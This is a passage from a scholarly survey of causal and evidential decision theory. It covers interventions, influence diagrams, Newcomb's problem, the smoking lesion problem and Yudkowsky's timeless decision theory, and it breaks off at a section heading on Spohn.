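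An influence diagram in "canonical form" represents these relations. Everything the decisions can change is downstream of them and is a deterministic function of its parents. Added nodes, called mapping variables, represent the uncertainty, and the decisions cannot change them. For the patient, one mapping variable describes how taking the treatment depends on the recommendation, with the values complier, defier, always taker and never taker. Another describes how recovery depends on the treatment, with the values helped, hurt, always cured and never cured. The two may be correlated, for example because a gene influences both.

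A canonical diagram can answer questions about what would have happened. Suppose the doctor recommended the treatment, and the patient took it and recovered. To find out whether the patient would have recovered if the doctor had advised against it, Heckerman and Shachter copy the decision and everything it can change, give the copy the opposite recommendation, and let both versions share the same mapping variables. The evidence shows that the patient is either a complier or an always taker, and that the treatment helped or the patient would have recovered anyway. Only a complier whom the treatment helped would have stayed ill. An ordinary influence diagram cannot answer this question, because it gives the probability of recovery under each recommendation separately, not the joint probability of the two outcomes for the same patient.

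Heckerman and Shachter show that Pearl's structural equations are a special case of canonical form in which every variable has its own intervention and the mapping variables serve as the error terms. One can also translate canonical form into structural equations by adding hidden common causes where needed. In Newcomb's problem, though, a canonical diagram makes the contents of the box independent of the choice, as an ordinary influence diagram does.

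### Setting a value and changing its probabilities

Heckerman and Shachter distinguish "direct" interventions from "atomic" ones. A direct intervention on a variable can affect other things only through that variable. An atomic intervention is a direct one that can also force the variable to take any of its values, or leave it alone. A doctor's recommendation to take a treatment, or a small payment for taking it, is direct but not atomic, because it influences the patient's choice without determining it. A large payment isn't direct, since the patient might spend the money on better health care. The do-operator represents atomic interventions.

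The distinction matters because an influence that only changes a node's probabilities can leave the arrows into it intact. Suppose that, in the original lesion example, an advertising campaign halves the rate of smoking in both groups, from 80% to 40% among people with the lesion and from 20% to 10% among people without it. The campaign replaces the table for smoking in the factorisation instead of deleting it. Smokers are still four times as likely to have the lesion as not, and their cancer risk is still 0.5. The risk among non-smokers rises to 0.3, because a larger share of them now have the lesion. It is still lower than the risk among smokers, so smoking still predicts cancer after the campaign.

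Randomness alone doesn't preserve the correlation. If everyone decided whether to smoke by tossing a coin, the probability of smoking would still be one half, but it would no longer depend on the lesion. The risk would be 0.35 for smokers and non-smokers alike, as if someone had set their behaviour. The correlation disappears because the probabilities in the new table don't depend on the old causes. Setting a value is the extreme case, in which the table also puts all the probability on one act. Later work on games extends the idea to interventions on an agent's whole decision rule.

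### Deriving the graph from preferences

Heckerman and Shachter start from beliefs about what each act would change, whereas Schenone, an economist, starts from preferences, as Savage had done for probability. Schenone's decision-maker chooses a policy that sets some variables to particular values, then bets on the rest, which are left to nature. The bets reveal a separate probability distribution for each policy. One variable causes another if setting the first to different values, while interventions hold all the remaining variables fixed, changes how the decision-maker bets on the second.

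Four axioms connect these bets with causal graphs:

1. Causes do not run in circles. Any group of variables contains at least one with no cause inside the group.
2. Each cause of a variable carries information about it that the other causes do not supply, however many of them one has already observed or set.
3. If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent given the causes of both.
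4. Once all the causes of a variable have known values, it makes no difference to bets on that variable whether someone observed those values or set them.

Schenone also assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and that the model leaves out no common cause. He then proves that the first three axioms hold exactly when a directed acyclic graph represents the preferences, and that this graph is unique. Its arrows run from cause to effect in his sense, and it captures the independencies in the bettor's beliefs after every policy. If the fourth axiom also holds, the beliefs after each policy equal Pearl's do-probabilities.

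The division separates two assumptions that Pearl's method combines. Under the first three axioms alone, forcing people through college could change how their ability affects their earnings, and the graph could still represent a consistent set of beliefs. The fourth axiom rules this out, so a modeller can calculate the result of an intervention from the tables for undisturbed behaviour. Anyone who rejects that axiom for a particular case can still use the arrows but can't use the truncated factorisation.

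Schenone contrasts two bettors to explain why interventions need preferences of their own. One has learned that a Mr Kane freely chose to earn a college degree, and the other has forced him to get one. Only the first can infer something about Kane's ability from the degree. In this example, the person who intervenes is not the person whose education changes. In Newcomb's problem, one person fills both roles and nobody forces her to do anything, yet CDT tells her to evaluate her options as the second bettor would, as if her choice had been forced. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Glymour addressed whether a voluntary choice should count as an intervention.

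## The dispute over whether a choice is an intervention (1994 to 2023)

Meek and Glymour argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists is in effect about which of Schenone's two bettors a person making a choice resembles. Both camps can pick the option with the highest conditional expected utility, but they condition on different events. An evidential theorist conditions on an event E, such as smoking, and a causal theorist conditions on a separate event I, an action that brings E about. If they are right, the camps can agree about rational choice and still disagree about what happens when someone chooses.

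### A node for the intervention

To draw the thesis, a modeller gives the intervention a node of its own:

Intervention → Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

The new node works like the intervention variables in Pearl's early papers. Ordinary conditioning in a single distribution then covers both calculations.

In the original lesion story, half of the thousand people have the lesion. Suppose researchers pick 200 of the thousand at random, make 100 smoke and stop the other 100 from smoking. The remaining 800 keep to their usual habits, so 400 of them smoke, and 320 of those smokers have the lesion. Of the 100 people made to smoke, 50 have it. In total, 370 of the 500 smokers have the lesion, so learning that someone smokes raises the probability that they have it from 0.5 to 0.74, while learning that the researchers made them smoke leaves it at 0.5.

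Newcomb's problem has the same structure, so an agent takes both boxes if she thinks of herself as intervening and one box if she doesn't. Stern (2019) points out in *Decision and Intervention* that Meek and Glymour take no stand on which view of herself is correct.

The added node can also reveal an influence that a correlation hides. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes a world where smoking causes cancer, but a gene that inclines people to smoke also protects them from cancer, so the two effects cancel. Suppose half the population has the gene, and 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke. Without smoking, carriers have a 0.1 risk of cancer and non-carriers 0.6, and smoking adds 0.3 for everyone. The risk is then 0.5 among both smokers and non-smokers, so an EDT agent who enjoys smoking sees no reason to abstain. But an intervention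 to smoke gives a risk of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for an intervention to abstain.

### Whether deliberation qualifies

Not every cause of an act counts as an intervention on it. Stern's dissertation, following Pearl and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, requires what Heckerman and Shachter call an atomic intervention, which can force any option and affects other things only through the act. It also requires that nothing in the graph causes the intervention, and that the intervention shares no cause with the variables there. Given the causal Markov condition, this last requirement makes the intervention independent of the act's other causes. A randomised experiment meets it because a coin toss has nothing to do with anyone's lesion. Deliberation may well meet the other conditions, since someone who decides to smoke normally harms her lungs only by smoking. The trouble comes when a predictor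 has studied how she deliberates. Her deliberation is then a link in the chain from predisposition to choice:

Prediction ← Predisposition → Deliberation → Choice

Conditioning on the conclusion of the agent's deliberation is as informative about the prediction as conditioning on her choice. Stern accepts this in *The Chances of Choices*. To represent herself as intervening, the agent would have to represent the predictor as unable to predict her, and she has no reason to think she is an exception to its record.

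The agent could be unsure whether her choice is an intervention. Let *t* be her confidence that it is, and suppose her act is no evidence about whether it is. With a 99% predictor, the probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.98 × (1 − *t*) higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The extra chance of the million outweighs the thousand unless *t* is above about 0.999. So an agent who conditions on her act one-boxes if she has even slight doubts that her choice is an intervention.

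Stern sets out a reply for two-boxers in the same paper. On this reply, a choice is genuine only if none of the other factors under consideration causes it, and norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should therefore admit that she is probably not making a genuine choice, but decide on the assumption that she is. This position is coherent, but it bases her decision on an assumption she is almost certain is false. It also depends entirely on the definition of a genuine choice. A one-boxer can adopt a weaker definition, on which a choice may have causes in the graph, and reach the opposite answer by the same rule.

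The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the requirement is mistaken. In *Interventionist Decision Theory Without Interventions* (2017), he considers a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Its errors might arise because it detects the agent's predisposition imperfectly, even though the predisposition fully determines the choice. In that case the choice has no independent cause, or "error term", so nothing in the world corresponds to the intervention node, yet the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz notes that robots face decisions too, and hardly anyone thinks they have free will outside the causal order.

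The predisposition may instead leave room for something else to influence the choice. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles. These could meet every technical condition for an intervention, but they aren't under her control and don't respond to what she believes or wants. If she conditions on them, she is working out how good it would be for her arm to twitch towards one box.

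A defender of interventions can avoid both objections by treating do(A = a) as a supposition rather than an event. Stern notes in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that one can read Pearl's operator this way, in which case its probabilities are not conditional probabilities, despite the notation. An agent can suppose that her choice has no other causes even if it does. This seems the better reading of CDT, but it gives up Meek and Glymour's reconciliation, because the two camps again use different rules. Causal theorists then need to justify supposing acts in this way.

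In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) begin with models that assign each action a distribution over outcomes and make no further causal assumptions. They then examine which assumptions, mainly about symmetry, could justify identifying actions with interventions.

### Uncertainty about the causal facts

Even an agent who is sure she is intervening faces a further problem when she conditions on the intervention. The causal Markov condition is plausible for objective chances, but an agent's own probabilities can violate it when she doesn't know the chances.

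In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes two meteorologists who forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai for the same day. The pessimist gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the optimist gives each 0.4. Both treat the events as independent. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so you give each forecaster a probability of 1/2 of being right, and your probability for bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, your probability that the pessimist is right rises to 2/3, and your probability for bad air in Shanghai rises to 0.67. You remain certain that the weather in one city has no causal connection with the air in the other.

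Schwarz works through a case where one of the two events is an intervention by the agent. She divides her confidence equally between two hypotheses. On one, the chance that she intervenes to perform some act is 0.9 and the chance of a certain outcome is also 0.9. On the other, both chances are 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent on each hypothesis. But intervening is evidence for the first, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of the outcome rises from 0.5 to

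0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she wants the outcome and decides by conditional probabilities, she will perform the act because it is evidence of the outcome. Causal theorists object to exactly this behaviour, so Meek and Glymour's rule doesn't always match causal decision theory.

Stern had already developed an "interventionist decision theory" that avoids this, in his dissertation and a 2017 article. It returns to Lewis's method of summing over hypotheses with fixed weights. In the explicit form that Schwarz gives it, the expected utility of an act is

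EU(a) = Σ_K Cr(K) · Σ_O Cr(O | do(A = a), K) · V(O)

where Cr is the agent's confidence, V is how much she values an outcome O, and each K is a causal hypothesis. A causal hypothesis pairs a graph with chances that satisfy the causal Markov condition for that graph. With fixed weights, the outcome in Schwarz's example has a probability of 0.5 either way.

The theory is meant for people who don't know what causes what. Suppose a smoker is unsure whether the true story is the original lesion story, in which smoking is harmless, or the modified one, in which it adds 20 percentage points to the risk of cancer. With the earlier utilities, smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining if the original story is true and 10 less if the modified one is. She should smoke only if she gives the original story a probability above one half.

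Lewis's dependency hypotheses are too detailed for any human to hold in mind, but a causal hypothesis can be much sparser. Stern lets the agent consider only the variables that matter to her decision, provided she includes any common causes of those variables. In Newcomb's problem, she cannot influence the prediction under any of the hypotheses she takes seriously, so she takes both boxes however she divides her confidence among them.

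Stern points out that if the graph includes the agent's decision, a causal hypothesis specifies the chance that she will decide one way or the other. An agent who knows that chance may seem to have nothing left to deliberate about. To avoid this, he suggests either leaving the intervention out of the graph or letting a hypothesis contain a set of chance distributions instead of just one.

Schwarz accepts the weighted sum but calls the theory "doubly causal", because it uses both fixed weights and interventions when either would be enough. His alternative keeps the fixed weights but replaces the intervention with conditioning on the ordinary act. He argues that the contents of the opaque box are no longer a matter of chance by the time the agent chooses, so she should consider two causal models. They have the same graph, but the predictor is certain to have expected one-boxing in the first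 and two-boxing in the second. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each model, so she two-boxes, and the calculation involves no intervention. Schwarz acknowledges that his alternative is more or less the theory of Lewis and Skyrms with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

It isn't clear that this makes interventions redundant, because that depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose she uses a single hypothesis, on which a predisposition leads to both choice and prediction and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditioning on the ordinary act within that hypothesis favours one-boxing, as it does for an EDT agent. Schwarz can reasonably reply that this hypothesis misdescribes the chances at the moment of choice, but then the agent has to settle what is already fixed before she does the calculation. Stern's version settles this by cutting the arrow.

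In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue the simpler rule. If every hypothesis assigns an option the same chance, taking that option is no evidence for any of them. If the chances of intervening in Schwarz's example are both 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the outcome keeps its probability of 0.5 when the agent intervenes. Stern argues that something like this would hold generally if, just before a genuine choice, the agent were as likely to choose one way as another. He grants that this assumption may sound naive to anyone who has thought about how upbringing and character shape what people do, and he leaves open whether to accept it. In Newcomb's problem, the assumption brings back the earlier difficulty, because no predictor could be right 99% of the time about choices that were equally likely to go either way.

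### Crystal balls and time travellers

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern constructs a new kind of Newcomblike problem from the correlation between two causes that arises when someone observes their common effect. On Muggsy's planet, either of two genes can cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy is short, finds smoking unpleasant and dreads cancer. If he abstains, he probably doesn't have the smoking gene, so his shortness is more likely to come from the cancer gene. An EDT agent in his place may therefore smoke, because smoking is evidence against having the cancer gene. A CDT agent abstains, because an intervention to smoke is no evidence about either gene.

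Muggsy's evidence is about something his choice doesn't affect. Cases where the agent has evidence about the effects of the choice itself, for instance from a crystal ball, are harder. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, applied Meek and Glymour's proposal to such cases. He agrees that CDT is best understood in terms of interventions, which means two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer could still accept the more modest thesis that, according to Stern, Hitchcock also defends. On this thesis, called "causal decision metatheory", causal models are useful mainly for making explicit one's assumptions about a decision and the question one is asking about it.

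Some philosophers had used such cases against standard versions of CDT. Andy Egan imagined a time traveller who hopes to prevent the fire at the library of Alexandria, although she knows that the books were lost. Price (2011) argued that a similar conflict arises in the present, between credences that follow the chances alone and credences that also take other evidence into account. If a reliable crystal ball shows a fair coin landing heads, the chance of heads is still one half, but that is a poor guide to betting.

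As Stern describes it, Hitchcock's strategy is to grant Egan's and Price's intuitions about what is rational and build an interventionist theory that agrees with them. He doesn't find the scenarios straightforward. Glymour suggested to him that the time traveller should perhaps instead conclude from the loss of the books that if she prevents the fire, she will somehow cause them to be hidden and presumed destroyed. Hitchcock mentions this but makes the assumption most favourable to Egan. He also considers an agent who knows what a particular intervention would lead to, whether or not she performs it. He notes that it would be highly unusual to learn this directly and then use it to revise one's beliefs about the past.

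Two of Stern's cases show why a general rule is hard to find. In one, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle reveals that your lungs will blacken. Lewis's version of CDT implies that you may as well smoke, because the damage is settled, while Jordan Howard Sobel's implies that you should abstain, because smoking would still raise the chance of cancer. Stern shares the intuition that Egan and Price rely on, so he wants a theory on which you smoke. An agent can get that result by first supposing the intervention and then conditioning on the blackened lungs, since the risk of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent smokes.

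The same procedure goes wrong for a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. The baby's prospects are better if the low weight is due to smoking than if it is due to a genetic condition. Suppose one baby in ten has the condition, and a baby is underweight if and only if it has the condition or its mother smokes. If she supposes an intervention to abstain and then conditions on the low weight, the baby is certain to have the condition. If she supposes an intervention to smoke, the probability of the condition is only 0.1. She would therefore choose to smoke, even though smoking can't change whether her baby has the condition.

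Reversing the order helps her. If half of all mothers smoke regardless of the condition, then conditioning on low weight gives the condition a probability of 0.18, and intervening afterwards does not change that probability. But in the case of the blackened lungs, reversing the order treats the state of the lungs as still unsettled, so the agent abstains to prevent something she knows will happen. Stern concludes that interventionists need a new way of updating on evidence about the outcome. He thinks this new way is principled only if they replace their usual conception of choice with one he draws from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey's conception gives the same results as the usual one in all other cases.

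These cases challenge the procedure for evaluating an intervention, but they less clearly count against CDT itself. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as a belief about future events that is caused by those events. He thinks it poses no new threat to the version of CDT he develops.

### Whether intervening is a kind of conditioning

Meek and Glymour's claim that both camps condition has also had a mathematical defence. The philosopher Franz Huber works with acyclic causal models, in which "exogenous" variables have no causes inside the model and equations determine everything else from them. A full set of values for the exogenous variables is a context. Huber shows in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities after an intervention setting X to x are

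Pr_x(·) = Σ_u Pr(· | x, u) · Pr(u)

where u runs over the contexts. In words, one conditions on x together with each context in turn, then averages the results using the contexts' original probabilities. Huber reads this as conditioning on more than the fact that x is true. The agent has also learned that someone *made* x true without changing the context.

He gives a second formula that replaces the whole context with the causes of X. In the smoking lesion problem, it averages the cancer risks of smokers with and without the lesion, weighting them by the lesion's original probabilities, whereas ordinary conditioning would use the lesion's probabilities among smokers. Both sides therefore condition at some point. As with Lewis's formula, they differ only over whether the act may change the weights, and the formula does not settle that question.

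An earlier version of the paper, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, makes a stronger claim. In it, Huber adds possible worlds that violate the model's equations and gives them positive probability. Suppose the lesion always leads to smoking and cancer, and nothing else leads to either. The equations then allow only two worlds, one with all three and one with none. Huber's larger set also includes a world in which someone without the lesion smokes and stays healthy. When the equations are altered to make a person smoke, they allow only that world and the one with all three. Intervening to make the person smoke amounts to conditioning on that pair of worlds.

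The result is a conditional probability, but it matches the interventional one only if the relative probabilities of the two worlds in the pair make the lesion as common among people who are made to smoke as it is in the population. This is the same independence requirement, applied to the enlarged distribution. A one-boxer who thinks her predisposition would show in any choice she made will not accept the corresponding constraint for Newcomb's problem.

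Huber concludes that CDT, at least in Meek and Glymour's version, is a species of EDT that respects the principle of total evidence, which requires an agent to condition on everything she has learned. He writes that what she has learned often includes the information that she brings the act about "all by herself". An agent with that information two-boxes. The camps disagree about whether someone facing a 99% predictor has that information, so I would not count the result as a victory for either. It does show that a causal theorist needs no exotic kind of probability. Huber also claims that his approach has a practical advantage over Stern's weighted sum, because it allows a formula for expected utility that gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possible states of the world.

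### How people treat their own choices

The psychologists Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that ordinary people deliberate by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. On this proposal, a person who decides to act does not treat her action as evidence of whatever usually causes it.

In *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (2009), Hagmayer and Sloman reported four experiments. The first two tested whether people choose according to the statistical relation between an action and an outcome or the causal structure behind it, and participants followed the causal structure. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly, and the results suggested that they used causal models to predict the outcome of each option. Hagmayer and Sloman also discussed boundary conditions and faulty inferences,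 including self-deception, in which people act as if producing a sign of something good would cause the good thing itself.

In a 2014 talk, *Causal Models and Intervention in Counterfactual Reasoning, Decision Making, and Judgment*, Sloman reported that when people interpret conditional statements, they generally don't treat a counterfactual effect as evidence for its causes, but sometimes do so to keep the statement true.

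These experiments are evidence that people other than philosophers think of choices as interventions, but weaker evidence that people are causal decision theorists. Suppose someone takes up a habit because she has just read that it is correlated with good health. Few people in the original statistics had that reason, so her act may not be a sign of the hidden cause. If she recognises this, an evidential theorist and a causal theorist will give her the same advice. An experiment could separate the theories only if participants believed that their choices were still signs of the hidden cause after they had taken all their reasons into account.

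Even a clearer result would not settle how people ought to choose. Most people might treat their choices as interventions because they usually are close to interventions, and then do the same out of habit when a predictor has studied them. Self-deception does not settle the question either, because it counts as a mistake only if one already holds that a person should not choose an act for what it indicates about her.

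## Correlated computations with no causal path between them (2009 to 2014)

Two processes can be correlated for a reasoner even though a correct graph of their physical causes makes them independent. People who argue about whether a choice is an intervention mostly agree on the graph and disagree on which arrows to cut, but in this case the graph has no path between the processes to cut or keep. Yudkowsky argued that such correlations exist in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), using an example about calculators. He had sketched the argument in an online post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009).

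### Two calculators and one sum

One calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. Both are about to compute 678 × 987 and display the result at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time. You have inspected every transistor in both machines and know that each will carry out this multiplication. You haven't worked out the product, but a source you trust has told you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You don't know which, but you expect the two screens to match.

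We write 1 for 669,186 and 0 for 669,168. Yudkowsky's calculators are reliable, but suppose that each independently shows the wrong one of these two numbers 1% of the time. Both are right with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and both are wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so they agree with probability 0.9802.

The graph of physical causes gives another figure:

Mongolia screen ← Mongolia calculator ← Factory → Neptune calculator → Neptune screen

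You know the state of both calculators, so the causal Markov condition makes the screens independent. You assign probability 1/2 to each screen showing 1, so the graph implies that they agree with probability 1/2.

| | Physical graph | Your actual expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 1 | 0.25 | 0.4901 |
| Both show 0 | 0.25 | 0.4901 |
| Only Mongolia shows 1 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Only Neptune shows 1 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

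Yudkowsky uses bets to show that the difference matters. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 1 and Neptune shows 0. Someone who trusts the physical graph will value it at $25, but it is worth 99 cents. A second ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 1 *or* Neptune shows 0. It is worth about $2.08, yet the same person will value it at $1.58 and turn it down.

His remedy is to add a logical node, which stands for the output of a computation as distinct from any device that carries it out:

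Mongolia screen ← Answer → Neptune screen

The answer is 1 with probability 1/2, and each screen shows the true answer with probability 0.99. If you see Mongolia show 1, your probability that the answer is 1 rises to 0.99, and your probability that Neptune shows 1 rises to 0.9802. If there is a third machine, and two screens show 1 and one shows 0, the answer is 1 with probability 0.99, because the 0 cancels one of the 1s. Once you know the answer for certain, seeing one screen doesn't change your probabilities for the others. The node behaves like an ordinary common cause in all these respects.

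### Whether the factory would do instead

The obvious physical candidate for the common cause, a shared design history, explains only why both machines multiply, which you already know. Once you know a machine's state, knowing its origin doesn't help you predict what it will display, and two machines from unrelated makers would agree just as often.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a case in which a physical cause is enough to explain the correlation. Someone rolls a die, seals two copies of the result in envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. In each place a confederate rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. The two sums are correlated. A sum of 10 in Mongolia means that the envelope holds at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. The correlation disappears once someone looks inside the envelopes, but the calculators' results stay correlated even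 after someone inspects the calculators' insides.

Design history matters more when inspection isn't possible. If you knew only that one factory had made both machines, that would be evidence that they run the same program. For two people with similar upbringings, evidence of this kind may be most of what anyone has, and an ordinary common cause could then explain much of the correlation. The calculator argument, by contrast, requires a reasoner who knows all the relevant facts about the machines but not what those facts imply.

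### Whether the Markov condition fails

Suppose someone else can do any sum instantly and knows that the answer is 1. For her, each screen shows 1 with probability 0.99, independently of the other, so she too expects them to agree with probability 0.9802. The physical graph is correct for her. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows everything that follows from her beliefs, would have no uncertainty about calculations.

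So the calculators are not a counterexample to the Markov condition as a claim about objective chances. The figure of 0.5 comes from representing your ignorance as a separate 50% chance of showing 1 in each screen's table, when the same unknown number belongs in both. In much the same way, averaging over the forecasts of Stern's two meteorologists made rain in New Orleans correlate with bad air in Shanghai. With the calculators, though, one of the two hypotheses is mathematically impossible, and you could work out which by reasoning.

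Instead of adding a logical node, you could keep two copies of the physical graph, one for each possible answer, and average over them with equal weights. The probabilities would be the same. The two methods differ only when the unknown output is an agent's own decision. In that case, a follower of Lewis would keep the weights on the two hypotheses fixed while comparing acts, but Yudkowsky wants the agent to set the logical node.

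Some statisticians would object earlier in the argument, because 678 × 987 has one fixed value and so has no probability. Yudkowsky replies with a forced choice between two gambles. In the first you get shot if the answer is 669,186, and in the second you get shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication takes the first gamble, and enough choices like this would reveal something that works just like a probability of one half. I find this convincing, but it shows only that a reasoner needs something like a probability for the answer, not that it belongs in a causal graph.

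Yudkowsky himself concludes that Bayesian networks are poorly suited to uncertainty about proofs. In a causal chain A → B → C → D, someone who knows A can usually still learn about D by observing C. But if A, B, C and D are mathematical statements, each of which implies the next, knowing that A is true is enough to establish D. He treats provably equivalent computations as one node and leaves the general problem open. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists other gaps, including computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without simulating them.

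### From calculators to decisions

An agent's decision can also be the output of a computation that runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, an agent whose mind runs on hardware that others can copy exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings and runs the copy through Newcomb's problem. It fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses. An observer who had examined Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., but hadn't worked out what he would do, would still expect Andy's choice to match the copy's. The graph therefore needs a logical node with an arrow to each of them:

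Copy's choice ← Output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice

Yudkowsky compares this with the reasoning of Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and can infer the contents of the box from another player's choice. When his own turn comes, Bob cuts the arrow into his choice and treats the contents as independent of it. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has switched to a graph that would not have predicted any of the earlier games. In Andy's case, using that graph also means imagining that one computation gives two different outputs.

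A deterministic computation has only one output, so anyone who compares two options must imagine at least one impossible world. This weakens the complaint about impossible worlds. Yudkowsky admits that his own theory also requires imagining them, but he says that Bob can see the contradiction as he imagines it, while an agent who sets the output of her own computation can't yet tell which of her imagined worlds is impossible.

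### Timeless decision theory

In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent treats the output of her decision computation as the variable to set. She picks the output a that maximises

E[U | do(Output = a), initial state of the computation]

where the do-operator works as before, except that it applies to the logical node. A predictor that is only 99% accurate isn't running the agent's computation exactly, so Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the output to the prediction and gives the prediction an error rate. He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc. In both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between copies, each option then has the same value as conditioning gives it, so a TDT agent takes one box and cooperates.

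TDT differs from EDT on the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky's version, chewing gum replaces smoking and protects against fatal throat abscesses, but a gene makes people prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses, compared with 8% and 11% among people without it. Chewing is safer in both groups, although chewers die far more often than non-chewers overall.

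Yudkowsky supposes that the gene influences choices by making carriers run one decision computation and everyone else another. It doesn't affect what either computation outputs. If the carriers' computation output "avoid gum", all carriers would avoid gum and more of them would die, but the same number of people would have the gene. A TDT agent therefore chews. The prediction depends on the output of the agent's computation, while the gene only affects which computation the agent runs. This difference, which is missing from a CDT agent's graph, is a reason to treat the lesion and the predictor differently even when their probability tables match.

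The theory assumes that the agent knows a good deal about herself. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a TDT agent conditions on the initial state of her computation, so that she learns nothing further from outside influences on her decision and infers nothing about the causes of the output. The theory as formulated doesn't cover an agent who can't observe her own utility function. Eells's tickle defence likewise relied on an agent noticing her own craving.

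Yudkowsky also argues that only a TDT agent can test the predictions she uses to choose. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of 100 past games, and a CDT agent takes 63% as her own probability. Someone offers her a button that takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full. The bet pays $500 in total if she wins, so she calculates that it adds $215 to her expected winnings. But the predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes and left the opaque box empty, so she loses the $100. A CDT agent who foresees her own choice would expect an empty box and turn down the bet. The argument therefore counts against relying on past frequencies while ignoring what one knows about oneself, and CDT doesn't require agents to do that.

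Keeping the correlation can also lead to a lower payoff. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a contest in which someone submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against TDT programs. Each program gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. A TDT program is equally likely to face another TDT program or the submitted one. If the submitted program runs CDT and always defects, a TDT program's expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The CDT program then gets 6, while a TDT program submitted in its place would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed an advantage for TDT only in problems where the payoff depends on what an agent decides and not on the algorithm it uses to decide. He described his claim fairly, but it doesn't cover many situations in which agents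 can read each other's code.

The calculator example shows that a reasoner should draw conclusions about one screen from the other, which is conditioning. It doesn't justify intervening on the logical node, since nobody can set 678 × 987 to a new value and see what the screens show. Yudkowsky says that in using the node he claims only that uncertainty about computations follows the same rules as uncertainty about causes, not that computations exist apart from the physical world. He also says that one can use his diagrams without adopting TDT. A two-boxer could use the diagram for Andy to predict what Andy and his copy will do, and still evaluate Andy's options by intervening on the button he presses.

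### Which node belongs to the agent

Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, separates the choice of node from the rest of the theory. She points out that Pearl's procedure for computing what would happen if a variable had another value doesn't determine which variable an agent should vary when it considers its options. She describes three kinds of agent that apply the procedure to different nodes.

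| Node the agent sets | Newcomb's problem, with a brain scan | Prisoner's dilemma with a distant copy |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions | Takes one box | Defects |
| The output of its algorithm | Takes one box | Cooperates |

An agent that treats its decision as setting its action follows causal decision theory (CDT). An agent that treats its decision as setting its internal circuitry reasons that different circuitry would have produced a different scan, and so a different prediction. But its circuitry has no influence on a copy that can't scan it, so this agent cooperates only if its circuitry physically causes the other player to cooperate. An agent that treats its decision as setting the output of its algorithm can cooperate without that physical influence if it thinks the other player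 is probably running the same algorithm.

Each of these agents ignores the causes of the node it sets. A commenter on Salamon's post concluded that each must therefore treat its node as uncorrelated with everything except the node's effects. The innards agent thus ignores correlations between its circuitry and a distant copy's, just as the CDT agent ignores the correlation between its action and the prediction. Moving the intervention upstream changes which correlations the agent ignores, but it can still ignore some.

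Another commenter imagined a predictor that looks only at the colour of a dot on the player's forehead. A red dot marks a mental defect that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot marks a working brain. So far everyone with a working brain has taken both boxes, so the forecasts have been perfect. The commenter expected every theory under discussion to recommend two boxes here. That seems right for an agent that sets its action or its output, since neither affects the dot. For an agent that sets its innards, the answer depends on whether the circuitry produces the dot, and the modeller can't work out where to put the arrow from the predictor's accuracy alone.

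Commenters on the post disagreed most sharply about the "Platonic" computation in the third kind of agent. One reader compared it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Another said that explaining why two plants are similar doesn't require an ideal plant, and that one should likewise compare the processes in two heads directly. This reader also noted that it may be impossible to find out whether two programs always give the same results. That is a practical problem because anyone who builds such a graph has to decide when two devices share a node. The decision is easy for two calculators given the same sum, but harder for two people who both find defection tempting.

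### Spohn's reflexive models

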